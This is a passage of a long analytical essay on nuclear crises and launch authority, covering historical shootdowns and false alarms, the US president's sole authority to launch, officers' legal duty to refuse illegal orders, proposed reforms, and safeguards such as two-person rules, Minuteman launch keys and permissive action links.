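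Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he hesitated until the aircraft was about ten miles away because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The delay did not help, since the reports he received in those last minutes were worse than the earlier ones.

Eighteen miles away, the captain of the USS Sides judged the same aircraft harmless because it was not flying towards his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew identified it as a regular civilian flight and said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The published timeline, which has many deletions, records no message to Rogers about any of this.

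Crowe said that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers therefore treated the aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, unlike Petrov, who had treated his alarm as false until something confirmed it. Recent experience encouraged Rogers's assumption. Of the 150 times American ships in the area had challenged aircraft in the previous month, 125 involved Iranian military planes and only two involved airliners. However, more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and the inquiry found no record of an F-14 bombing a ship.

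The error also passed up the chain of command. The Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and its later report repeated the false altitude and speed. On the same day, President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). The inquiry blamed Iran for starting the gunboat fight, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters at the time. Rogers may therefore have acted hastily before the airliner took off, when he chased the boats.

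### The U-2 over Cuba

The Soviet officers who shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October 1962 had much longer to think, and they identified their target correctly. Generals Leonid Garbuz and Stepan Grechko watched the plane on a screen in Havana for over an hour. Their orders were to hold fire unless attacked. According to HistoryNet, they telephoned the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, could not reach him, and tried again as the plane turned for its last pass. Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down such planes and had not received it. "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves," Grechko said. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

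Both generals expected an American invasion at any moment. Still, Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962) told Khrushchev the next day, in *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, that the aim was to keep the photographs out of American hands. The generals had to decide before the plane left their range, but letting it go would have lost the Soviet side some secrecy and no lives. They took Pliyev's silence as permission, though they could equally have taken it as a reason to wait. They also did not know how the negotiations were going. The defence minister, Malinovsky, told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack was emerging. Malinovsky followed this mild rebuke with firmer rules in a second telegram that evening, which grounded the fighters as well and referred to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles.

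Restraint in Washington then limited the damage. Kennedy had agreed beforehand that if a U-2 was shot down, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had proposed doing so within two hours. When a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy put off the strike, against the advice of most of his team.

### The second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin

In August 1964 American officers on the scene expressed doubts about a reported second North Vietnamese attack, but Washington retaliated anyway. North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the destroyer Maddox on 2 August. Two nights later, in a storm, the Maddox and another destroyer reported more than 20 torpedoes and fired over 370 shells at radar contacts. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who searched the area from low altitude for more than 90 minutes, saw no boats. Sonar operators had probably heard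 the Maddox's own propellers echoing off its rudder during sharp turns.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) reports that the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, sent an urgent message that many of the contacts looked doubtful and recommended a "complete evaluation before any further action taken". The message reached Washington at 1.27 p.m. About an hour and twenty minutes later, Herrick reported that he was certain the original ambush was genuine, though the rest was confusing. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, advised McNamara to delay any strike until they knew what had happened. An intercepted North Vietnamese message then seemed to describe the battle, and Sharp said the intercept "pins it down better than anything so far". President Johnson announced retaliation on television at 11.36 p.m., ten hours after Herrick's warning. Within three days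 Congress gave him the authority he used to widen the war.

There had been no second attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), established from the agency's files that the North Vietnamese navy spent that night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August. Hanyok explains in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that analysts had combined two unrelated messages into one translation, which became the administration's main proof. The agency left nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its reports. The Naval Institute's article describes some of the intelligence as falsified, but Hanyok more carefully describes genuine fragments taken out of context by people trying to support the Navy's claim. Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, later disputed parts of this in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but accepted that Hanyok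 had strengthened the case against a second attack.

Officials relied on a second source of evidence, which is supposed to catch such mistakes, to override people who were right to doubt the report. American listening posts had heard North Vietnamese boats and headquarters communicating during the real attack, and the absence of comparable traffic on the 4th should also have counted against the report. Fear explains the sailors' shooting better than it explains the decision in Washington, where nobody was in danger and Johnson faced an election in three months.

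### Two more airliners

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air 007 strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Anchorage to Seoul, probably because its crew had left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading. Soviet controllers assumed it was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, which had been flying nearby that night. They tracked the intruder on and off for about two hours, but it was minutes from leaving Soviet airspace when a fighter caught up with it near Sakhalin. Transcripts that Russia gave to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, show that General Valery Kamensky wanted to find out whether the plane might be civilian. General Anatoly Kornukov dismissed the idea because it had already crossed Kamchatka without identifying itself.

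The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, was in the best position to check what the aircraft was. He later told interviewers that he had seen blinking lights and two rows of windows and had known it was a civilian type of aircraft, but did not tell his controllers because they did not ask. His warning bursts had no tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably never saw them. Soviet officers had also got into trouble that April for failing to respond when American naval aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island, so letting another intruder escape looked risky for their careers.

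On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace or warned airlines, as Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight* reports. Canadian investigators found no evidence of premeditation, according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* (2021). They thought the missile unit was probably misaligned, and also blamed "numerous command and control failures" (quoted in SooToday's *Reckless acts and omissions by Iran caused deadly Flight 752 crash*).

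Iran's investigators put the misalignment at more than 100 degrees, enough to make a plane climbing away from the airport seem to approach from somewhere else. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. That may be true, but it also shifts blame to the lowest level, because the officials who left civilian flights in the air during an alert had more than ten seconds to make that decision.

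### Timetables in July 1914

Haste can also build up among governments over several days. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary waited almost a month before sending Serbia an ultimatum. It then declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia ordered general mobilisation on the 30th, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontiers by rail, on schedules that staff officers had spent years preparing. Every general staff feared that its army would fight at a disadvantage if it mobilised late.

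The Russian and German emperors both hesitated in the summer of 1914. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July after a telegram from Wilhelm II, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day. His chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had promised to smash his telephone once the order came, so that nobody could reach him with another cancellation. On 1 August Wilhelm, who briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. After the war, the head of the army's railway section wrote a book to show that he could have redirected much of the deployment.

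Historians disagree about how far such plans bound the leaders. A. J. P. Taylor, in *War by Timetable* (1969), argued that railway schedules led governments into a war none of them had decided on. Marc Trachtenberg replied in a 1990 article, *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, that leading politicians understood what mobilisation would lead to and chose it anyway. Fritz Fischer had earlier blamed German leaders for deliberately risking a general war, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility more widely.

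The timetable argument is strongest for Germany, whose plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilising. Russia could have kept a mobilised army behind its border for weeks. The schedules shortened the time for second thoughts, but someone had approved them, and leaders who badly wanted to avoid war could have accepted the military disadvantage of waiting. The example may also have encouraged restraint later. A book review on Bunk, a history website, mentions the common belief that Kennedy learned to resist his generals in 1962 from *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began.

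### What separates restraint from haste

| Case | Time to decide | Expected a hostile act? | Who decided | Second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held back** | | | | |
| Petrov | Minutes | Doubted it | Lieutenant colonel | Sensor picture, later radar |
| B-59 | Minutes or less | Yes | Submarine captain | Colleague who saw the signal light |
| Perroots | Days | No | Intelligence chief advising a general | Incomplete reports |
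| Jackson | Three days | No | General | Had met the Russian commander |
| **Attacked** | | | | |
| U-2 over Cuba | Over an hour | Yes | Two generals | Commander, not reached |
| Gulf of Tonkin | About ten hours | Yes | President | Intercepts, misread |
| Korean Air 007 | Two hours, then minutes | Yes | Air defence generals | Pilot, not asked |
| Vincennes | Under four minutes | Yes | Captain | Own console, USS Sides |
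| Flight 752 | Seconds, according to Iran | Yes | Missile operator | Command post, not reached |

Rank explains very little about who escalated and who held back, since generals and junior officers did both. The time available for a decision explains less than one might expect, since Petrov held back with only minutes to decide and Johnson attacked despite having ten hours. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to get better information. Fear does not separate the two groups either, because Petrov's crew and the men on B-59 were frightened, and the officials who ordered the Tonkin strikes were in no physical danger.

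Whether people expected a hostile act fits the outcomes better. They already expected one in all five decisions to attack, but in only one of the four cases of restraint. That case was B-59, where Savitsky apparently thought he was under attack until, in some accounts, Arkhipov pointed out the American signals. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial had no such evidence to show Rogers and ranked below him. But Kamensky outranked Kornukov, and the Korean airliner was still shot down despite his doubt.

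What people thought they would lose by waiting may matter even more. Petrov knew that radar would soon show if he was wrong. Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited another minute, the generals in Havana and on Sakhalin were about to lose their target, and the general staffs of 1914 feared losing the first battles. Tonkin fits less well, because Johnson would have given up only a prompt reply by waiting a day. Launch on warning would put a national leader in something like Rogers's position.

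The two groups are not well matched, however. Petrov and Perroots could only report or advise, and Jackson refused to start a confrontation, whereas most of the attackers had a weapon ready and could order its use. All five attacks were also conventional. An officer who would fire at one aircraft might hesitate to fire a nuclear weapon, and the safeguards around nuclear weapons are stricter.

Nine cases are too few to settle whether expecting an attack makes people more likely to escalate. If it had no effect, there would be a one in 21 chance that the three cases where the person did not expect an attack would all be among the four examples of restraint. But the judgements about who expected an attack come from accounts written after the outcome was known. Petrov served in a tense year and gave his alarm an even chance of being real. If he counts as expecting an attack, the chance rises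 to one in six.

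## Who can stop a leader's order to launch

James Stockdale, the pilot who saw no enemy boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, still led one of the air strikes that President Johnson ordered in response to the reported attack. Officers usually carry out an order that comes through the proper channels, even if they doubt the reason for it. In the United States, the order to launch nuclear weapons comes from the president, who needs nobody's agreement. Officers may refuse only if the order is illegal.

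### How one person came to decide

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a restraint on the armed forces. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August 1945. When President Truman found out, he told commanders not to use another one without his explicit approval. He had played little part in the first order. Knight-Boyle shows that the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved it.

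The National Security Council wrote the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike into a policy paper in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. That authority rests mainly on tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. John F. Kennedy told a Danish minister in 1962 that logic did not require the arrangement, but that "History had given him this power." The rule kept generals from using the bomb on their own, but it left nobody with a clear right to stop the president.

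### From the president's call to the crews

Officers are better able to slow a launch order when the president contacts them than when they contact him. Feaver, who wrote *Armed Servants*, told senators this in November 2017, in a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). If the military wakes the president to report an attack, he has minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever he ordered. If the president wakes the military because he is angry and wants something done, he needs many people to cooperate, and their questions would slow him down.

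When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a formal decision conference, according to Knight-Boyle. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command would normally take part. But the president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it, and some of them may be unreachable in an emergency.

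The president then identifies himself with a code from a plastic card known as the biscuit. The code verifies only his identity, so it would still match if he were drunk, misinformed or giving an illegal order.

| Step | Who may object | Who can prevent a launch |
|---|---|---|
| President discusses options | Any adviser on the call | Only the president, by changing his mind |
| Command centre checks his code | The officer in charge, who can ask questions and bring in others | Officers at the centre, by not sending the message |
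| Strategic Command receives the order | Its commander and legal advisers | Probably the commander, if he acts before the message reaches the crews |
| Crews receive the message | Any crew member, with almost no information | Only many crews refusing together |
| Missiles are in flight | Nobody in a position to matter | Nobody |

A refusal at the command centre or Strategic Command might not last. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the president would probably tell the secretary of defense to order the reluctant commander to comply. If that failed, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander." He added that this would be a real constitutional crisis. Finding a compliant replacement takes time, and tempers might cool in the meantime if no enemy missiles are in the air.

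### When an officer must refuse

American military law makes obedience the safer choice for anyone in doubt. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, lets a court infer that an order was lawful, so an officer who refuses a merely questionable order does so at his own risk and may go to prison. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, so a soldier must refuse to massacre villagers. Someone who obeys an illegal order can plead that he was following orders, unless he knew it was illegal or any person of ordinary sense would have known.

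The law of armed conflict applies the same three tests to a nuclear strike as to any other attack. The strike must be militarily necessary, aim at military targets rather than civilians, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. A nuclear strike on a country that threatens nobody would fail all three. During a war, it is much easier to argue about whether a strike passes. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could show it would save 170 million American ones. Weaver saw little protection against a president who was "erratic in a war", but was not very worried about one who went mad on an ordinary day.

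A deranged president's order is still lawful if he picks a lawful option, so madness alone is not a legal ground for refusing it. The Constitution's remedy is the Twenty-fifth Amendment, under which the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can take away the president's powers. Nobody has used that provision against a president's will, and collecting the signatures would take far longer than sending a launch order.

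### What the commanders said in 2017

The 2017 hearing was the first by a congressional committee on launch authority since 1976. Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and one senator said colleagues feared that the president was unstable. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, testified that the military must refuse an illegal order, even from the president. The headline of PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) was fair, but the rest of his testimony was less reassuring. Kehler said he would have answered an order that had skipped the normal process with "I am not ready to proceed." When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

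General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, described a smoother process at a security conference in Halifax four days later. He said that if he received an illegal order, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects officers' legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

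Advance planning makes outright refusal even less likely. Military lawyers review the options in the president's book before he sees them, and they also review new options drawn up during a crisis, though more quickly. Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that once there was warning of an attack under way, "we were into a playbook" that had already passed legal review. An officer who refused to carry out one of these options would be contradicting the lawyers who had cleared it, and would have only minutes to explain why.

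Earlier approval cannot settle every question, though, because whether a strike is necessary and proportionate depends on the situation that day. Senator Todd Young distinguished between considering legal questions in advance and reaching firm conclusions about them. He also asked what standard an officer should use to judge an order, and neither McKeon nor Kehler could name one. An officer's best ground for refusing a pre-approved plan would probably be that the situation it was written for did not exist.

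### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to be a missile launch officer in 1973 when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him off the course, then moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". A board of inquiry ruled against him in 1975. The Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He lost his career after about two decades of service and later worked as a truck driver.

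Newspapers covered the case at the time, and the journalist Ron Rosenbaum later interviewed Hering, so the main facts are well established. Hering had asked what check existed above him, but he had not disobeyed anyone or challenged civilian control.

The Air Force had a serious argument that if crews assessed the president's sanity before turning their keys, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate at all. In 2017 Senator Marco Rubio made a similar point, warning against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked. McKeon said the system was meant to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant from such a decision and leave it to the four-star officers and the secretary of defense. That answers Hering only if those senior officials are willing and able to refuse an order.

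### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. The evidence is thin, and no written instruction has come to light. Newspapers reported within weeks of Nixon's resignation that Schlesinger had taken precautions, but they described a broader worry about White House orders that bypassed the normal chain of command. Knight-Boyle takes the nuclear version from an obituary published forty years later.

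If the story is true, Schlesinger gave himself and Kissinger a veto that no law provided. Schlesinger was in the chain of command, which runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders, but Kissinger was not. The veto would have let appointed civilians, rather than soldiers, overrule the elected president.

The evidence about General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, is much better because he testified about his actions. Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, to say that the United States was not planning to attack China. That day he also reviewed the launch procedure with officers of the Pentagon command centre. In *Peril* (2021), Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that Milley asked the officers individually to confirm that he was part of the procedure.

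Milley told Congress that he had not tried to put himself in the chain of command. In a September 2021 memorandum, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, he said he was in the "chain of communication", where his job was to help authenticate a launch order and make sure the president was "fully informed". His critics included Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary in January 2021, who said he had not authorised Milley's call to China and described it as insubordination. Rubio urged President Biden to dismiss Milley.

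Milley said he wanted to be told about a launch order but did not claim a right to block it, which is less authority than Schlesinger reportedly claimed. But Milley was a serving officer, so the charge of breaching civilian control is more serious in his case. If the president had told the command centre to leave Milley out, the officers there would have had no duty to obey Milley.

Neither Nixon nor Trump gave such an order, so nobody knows whether these precautions would have worked. Knight-Boyle quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, who call any solution that depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable".

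### Russia, Britain and India

Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision on nuclear use to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are also believed to have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but published accounts differ on whether either of them must agree before an order is valid. Podvig thinks a Soviet leader almost certainly could not launch alone, but that was under an earlier system. Today the General Staff would probably have to pass on an order, which would give its officers a chance to stall. Whether they have any right to object is unknown.

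In Britain the prime minister alone can authorise a launch, and military officers carry it out. Those officers swear allegiance to the monarch, not the prime minister, and some former insiders have suggested that the head of the armed forces could resist an irrational order on that basis, though nobody has tested the idea. Each prime minister also writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay secret, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A letter may reportedly leave the choice to the commander, who would then have more freedom to hold back than any American crew.

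India has the clearest official statement that the decision to use nuclear weapons is collective. In January 2003 its government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, could authorise their use. The announcement did not specify whether the other members could outvote the prime minister. India's policy of not using nuclear weapons first makes a committee more practical, because the government expects to decide after an attack rather than while a missile is in flight.

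### The argument over a second vote

Betts and Waxman published their own proposal five days after the Senate hearing. Before a nuclear first strike, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the president's order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. The rule would not apply while an enemy was attacking. Its main advantage is that officers could simply check for the certifications. A commander who received an order without them could decline it by following procedure, without having to interpret the law of war or judge the president's state of mind.

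The value of such a check depends on how often the second person would be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a second official would stop 60 percent of reckless first strikes but would also block 5 percent of justified ones, by being out of reach or misjudging the situation. If both errors were equally harmful, the check would be worthwhile as long as presidents gave more than one reckless order for every twelve justified ones. That condition is easy to meet, since justified first strikes should be extremely rare.

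The calculation leaves out the effect on enemies and allies, which is opponents' main concern. Rubio argued that Saddam Hussein may have held back chemical weapons in 1991 because he could not rule out a nuclear reply. All three witnesses agreed that some ambiguity helps deterrence. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reported that they also urged caution about changing the system. Feaver described a tension between making sure the weapons always work when the president needs them and preventing accidental or unauthorized use. Requiring another person's approval makes unwanted use less likely, but it also gives an enemy another person to kill or cut off to prevent a launch.

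People also disagree about who the second person should be. Knight-Boyle objects that the secretary of defense is unelected and owes the job to the president, who could choose someone compliant. Senator Tom Udall suggested the vice president, whom voters elect and the president cannot dismiss. Choosing the vice president would address both objections, but McKeon still thought it unwise to dilute the commander in chief's authority, and Feaver expected any such law to raise constitutional problems.

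Requiring a second vote to launch would still leave a large gap if the rule made an exception for enemy attack. A false alarm looks like an attack, so the rule would not apply on a night like Petrov's, when a second opinion might be most useful. Former defense secretary William Perry and the arms control advocate Tom Collina would address this danger by ending launch on warning and taking land-based missiles off alert. Weaver objects to taking them off alert because their guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail when crews restart them. He also fears that both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Ending launch on warning but keeping the missiles on alert would avoid both problems.

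According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the reform debate now centres on preventing an unwise first strike. A second vote suits that problem best, since the president would usually have time to consult someone.

### Iran and the dispute over illegal orders

Congress had passed none of these reforms by early December 2026. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. In May 2025, Representative Scott Peters proposed requiring the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. A newer House bill, H.R. 8902, would only require the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when there is no declaration of war. Notification might add some delay, but it would not give Congress a veto.

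A constitutional objection may do little once a president has given an order, as the war with Iran has shown. McKeon had testified in 2017 that if the United States started a war with Iran, Congress would have to authorise it. Trump ordered an attack on Iran without that approval on 28 February 2026, and many Democrats called it illegal (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*). The armed forces carried out the order anyway. Presidents of both parties have claimed broad powers to use force, so a commander could hardly treat such an order as patently illegal.

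In June both houses voted, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48, to order American troops out of the war. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that the resolution did not have the force of law and the fighting continued. A statute like Markey and Lieu's would be stronger, because officers could cite it when refusing an order. But a president would probably veto it, and the June majorities were far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

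The war also revived fears of nuclear use. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that the war should alert military and civilian leaders to the risk posed by Trump's psychology. In late October, more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). The commentator Tucker Carlson then warned that Trump might consider one, which is weak evidence that he was doing so. There is better evidence that his nuclear options are growing. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is increasing the number available to the president. If lawyers clear the new options in advance, officers will have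 fewer occasions to tell him that what he wants needs more work.

Refusing an order may also have become riskier. In late 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer, appeared in a video reminding service members that they can refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened him with a court-martial and later with demotion and a smaller pension, and Kelly sued Hegseth in January 2026, according to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026). A federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment in February. Hegseth had already withdrawn Milley's security clearance and dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

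The video was not about nuclear weapons, and the legal duty to refuse an illegal order has not changed. But in Kehler's account, a commander acting on that duty relied on a lawyer beside him who was willing to object. A serving general also has less protection than Kelly, who kept his Senate seat while he fought the case.

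## Two-person rules, codes and dual keys

Most of the devices around nuclear weapons are meant to prevent a launch that nobody in authority has ordered, whereas a commander who refuses an illegal order stops a launch that the president wants. Their designers face the conflict Feaver described to senators, because the weapons must always work when ordered but never without an order. A lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew whose code is missing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff once argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more. The two-person rule is a common way to manage the conflict, according to War on the Rocks, though it can work very differently in different countries.

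### Keys and votes in a Minuteman launch

The American two-person rule covers maintenance and code handling as well as launching. Anyone working near a nuclear weapon or its controls must have a second qualified person there watching. The launch procedure for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, requires agreement within a crew and then between crews. National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War sequence at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a museum:

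1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the speaker. The two officers check that it is authentic.
2. They unlock a small red safe that holds two launch keys. Each officer puts a personal padlock on the key box at the start of a shift, according to National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, so neither can open it alone.
3. They strap themselves in at their consoles. The commander reads out the codes, and the deputy repeats them.
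4. They turn their keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.
5. The key turn sends one vote to the missiles, which launch when a second vote arrives from another centre or an airborne command post.

All this takes less than five minutes, and no step requires the officers to decide whether the order makes sense. An officer with doubts can block the crew's vote by withholding a key. A crew can also send a signal to inhibit a launch, but several other crews can override it, as Wiese explains in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

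The second vote is not always necessary. In a letter in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), the former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that one crew can launch all fifty missiles in a squadron if it is the only crew to survive an attack, or if the others do nothing to stop it. Without this exception, an enemy could disable fifty missiles by destroying four of the five launch centres. In the original design, described in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a lone crew had to wait six hours, which gave any other surviving crew time to object.

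Officers have also found ways around the rule. In *When your security is too secure*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025) says he has read that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both keys, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string. This is hearsay, and a lone officer who turned both keys would normally still need a vote from another crew. Blair wrote from first-hand experience that crews regularly slept on duty when the rules required both officers to be awake, and that the officer keeping watch sometimes fell asleep too.

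### Why two officers may fail together

Suppose each of two officers would wrongly launch on one occasion in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the chance that both would do so on the same occasion is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The committee that wrote the 1961 study, led by James Fletcher, who later ran NASA, thought it wrong to assume that people working in similar conditions act independently. It had no systematic data, but it pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Both launch officers receive the same message and check it against the same codes. They have taken the same classes and simulator sessions, which last two to three months at Vandenberg in California and another month or two at their own base, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). In a crisis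 both would fear the same attack, and each could see the other reaching for a key. Fletcher's committee recommended a simple wall between them during a launch, to prevent coercion.

Suppose instead that on one occasion in 1,000 something misleads both officers at once, such as a convincing false order during a crisis, and each then has an even chance of launching. On the other 999 occasions, each has about a one in 2,000 chance of launching. Each officer still launches wrongly one time in 1,000 overall, but the two now do so together about one time in 4,000, or 250 times as often as in the original example.

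| | Both officers in one crew turn their keys | At least two of five crews vote to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Errors that cluster | About 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 2,700 |

The last figure assumes that the false order reaches all five crews and that none of them inhibits the launch. In that case, each crew has a one-in-four chance of voting to launch, so the chance that at least two of the five do is about 37 percent. Requiring a second vote protects very well against one rogue crew but does very little against an error that all the crews share.

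Shared training can also lead people to the same correct judgement, as it may have done when nearly every Soviet command centre ignored the mistaken alert order of the 1970s. Much depends on whether crews learn to recognise bad orders as well as to carry out good ones quickly.

### Locks that open with a code

A permissive action link, or PAL, stops anyone who lacks the code, however many people agree to use the weapon. President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces, on 6 June 1962. His directive, White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims:

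- to stop a psychotic individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures partly met the first aim. The last aim would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed those yet.

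The main device was an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the plug that armed the weapon. Kennedy chose the widest of five programmes, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to finish in August 1964. Wiesner also reassured commanders who feared losing the use of their weapons. Any level of command could hold the number, and in an emergency the American officer guarding the weapon could have it. Giving that officer the number would restore the old readiness but remove most of the new protection.

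Later PALs were much harder to defeat. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

### Dual keys in Britain and separate storage in the Soviet Union

Before permissive action links (PALs), the United States shared control of its Thor missiles in Britain through what Gower (2020) describes as dual-key control. The first of 60 missiles arrived in August 1958. British crews operated them while Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

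Unlike the two officers in a Minuteman crew, who answer to the same commander, the two Thor officers answered to different governments. A mistaken American order could not have launched the missiles unless the British government also agreed, so the two keys provided a somewhat independent check. That check would have been weaker if both governments had relied on the same false warning. The missiles were also in British hands, and an ally determined to fire them might have taken the American key by force. A PAL protects better against that danger because the code need not be kept at the base.

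The Soviet Union at first relied on keeping warheads and missiles apart. From 1958 a special directorate of the defence ministry stored the warheads, and early missiles stood on duty without them. After an order, the directorate's staff would have had to take the warheads out of storage, move them to the missiles and fit them. This was slow and required many people to cooperate, but it needed no coded lock. Podvig writes that devices similar to PALs came much later.

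Naval weapons were an exception because the directorate handed them over to a ship's crew. The men on B-59 therefore had physical control of their nuclear torpedo, whether or not three officers had to agree to fire it. Separation also ended for silo-based missiles, which stood ready with their warheads installed. The preliminary command then became the more important barrier.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

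Kennedy's 1962 directive did not cover Minuteman. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on PALs for the missile until it had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later recalled personally making sure that Minuteman got its locks. In January 2004 Blair told him that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

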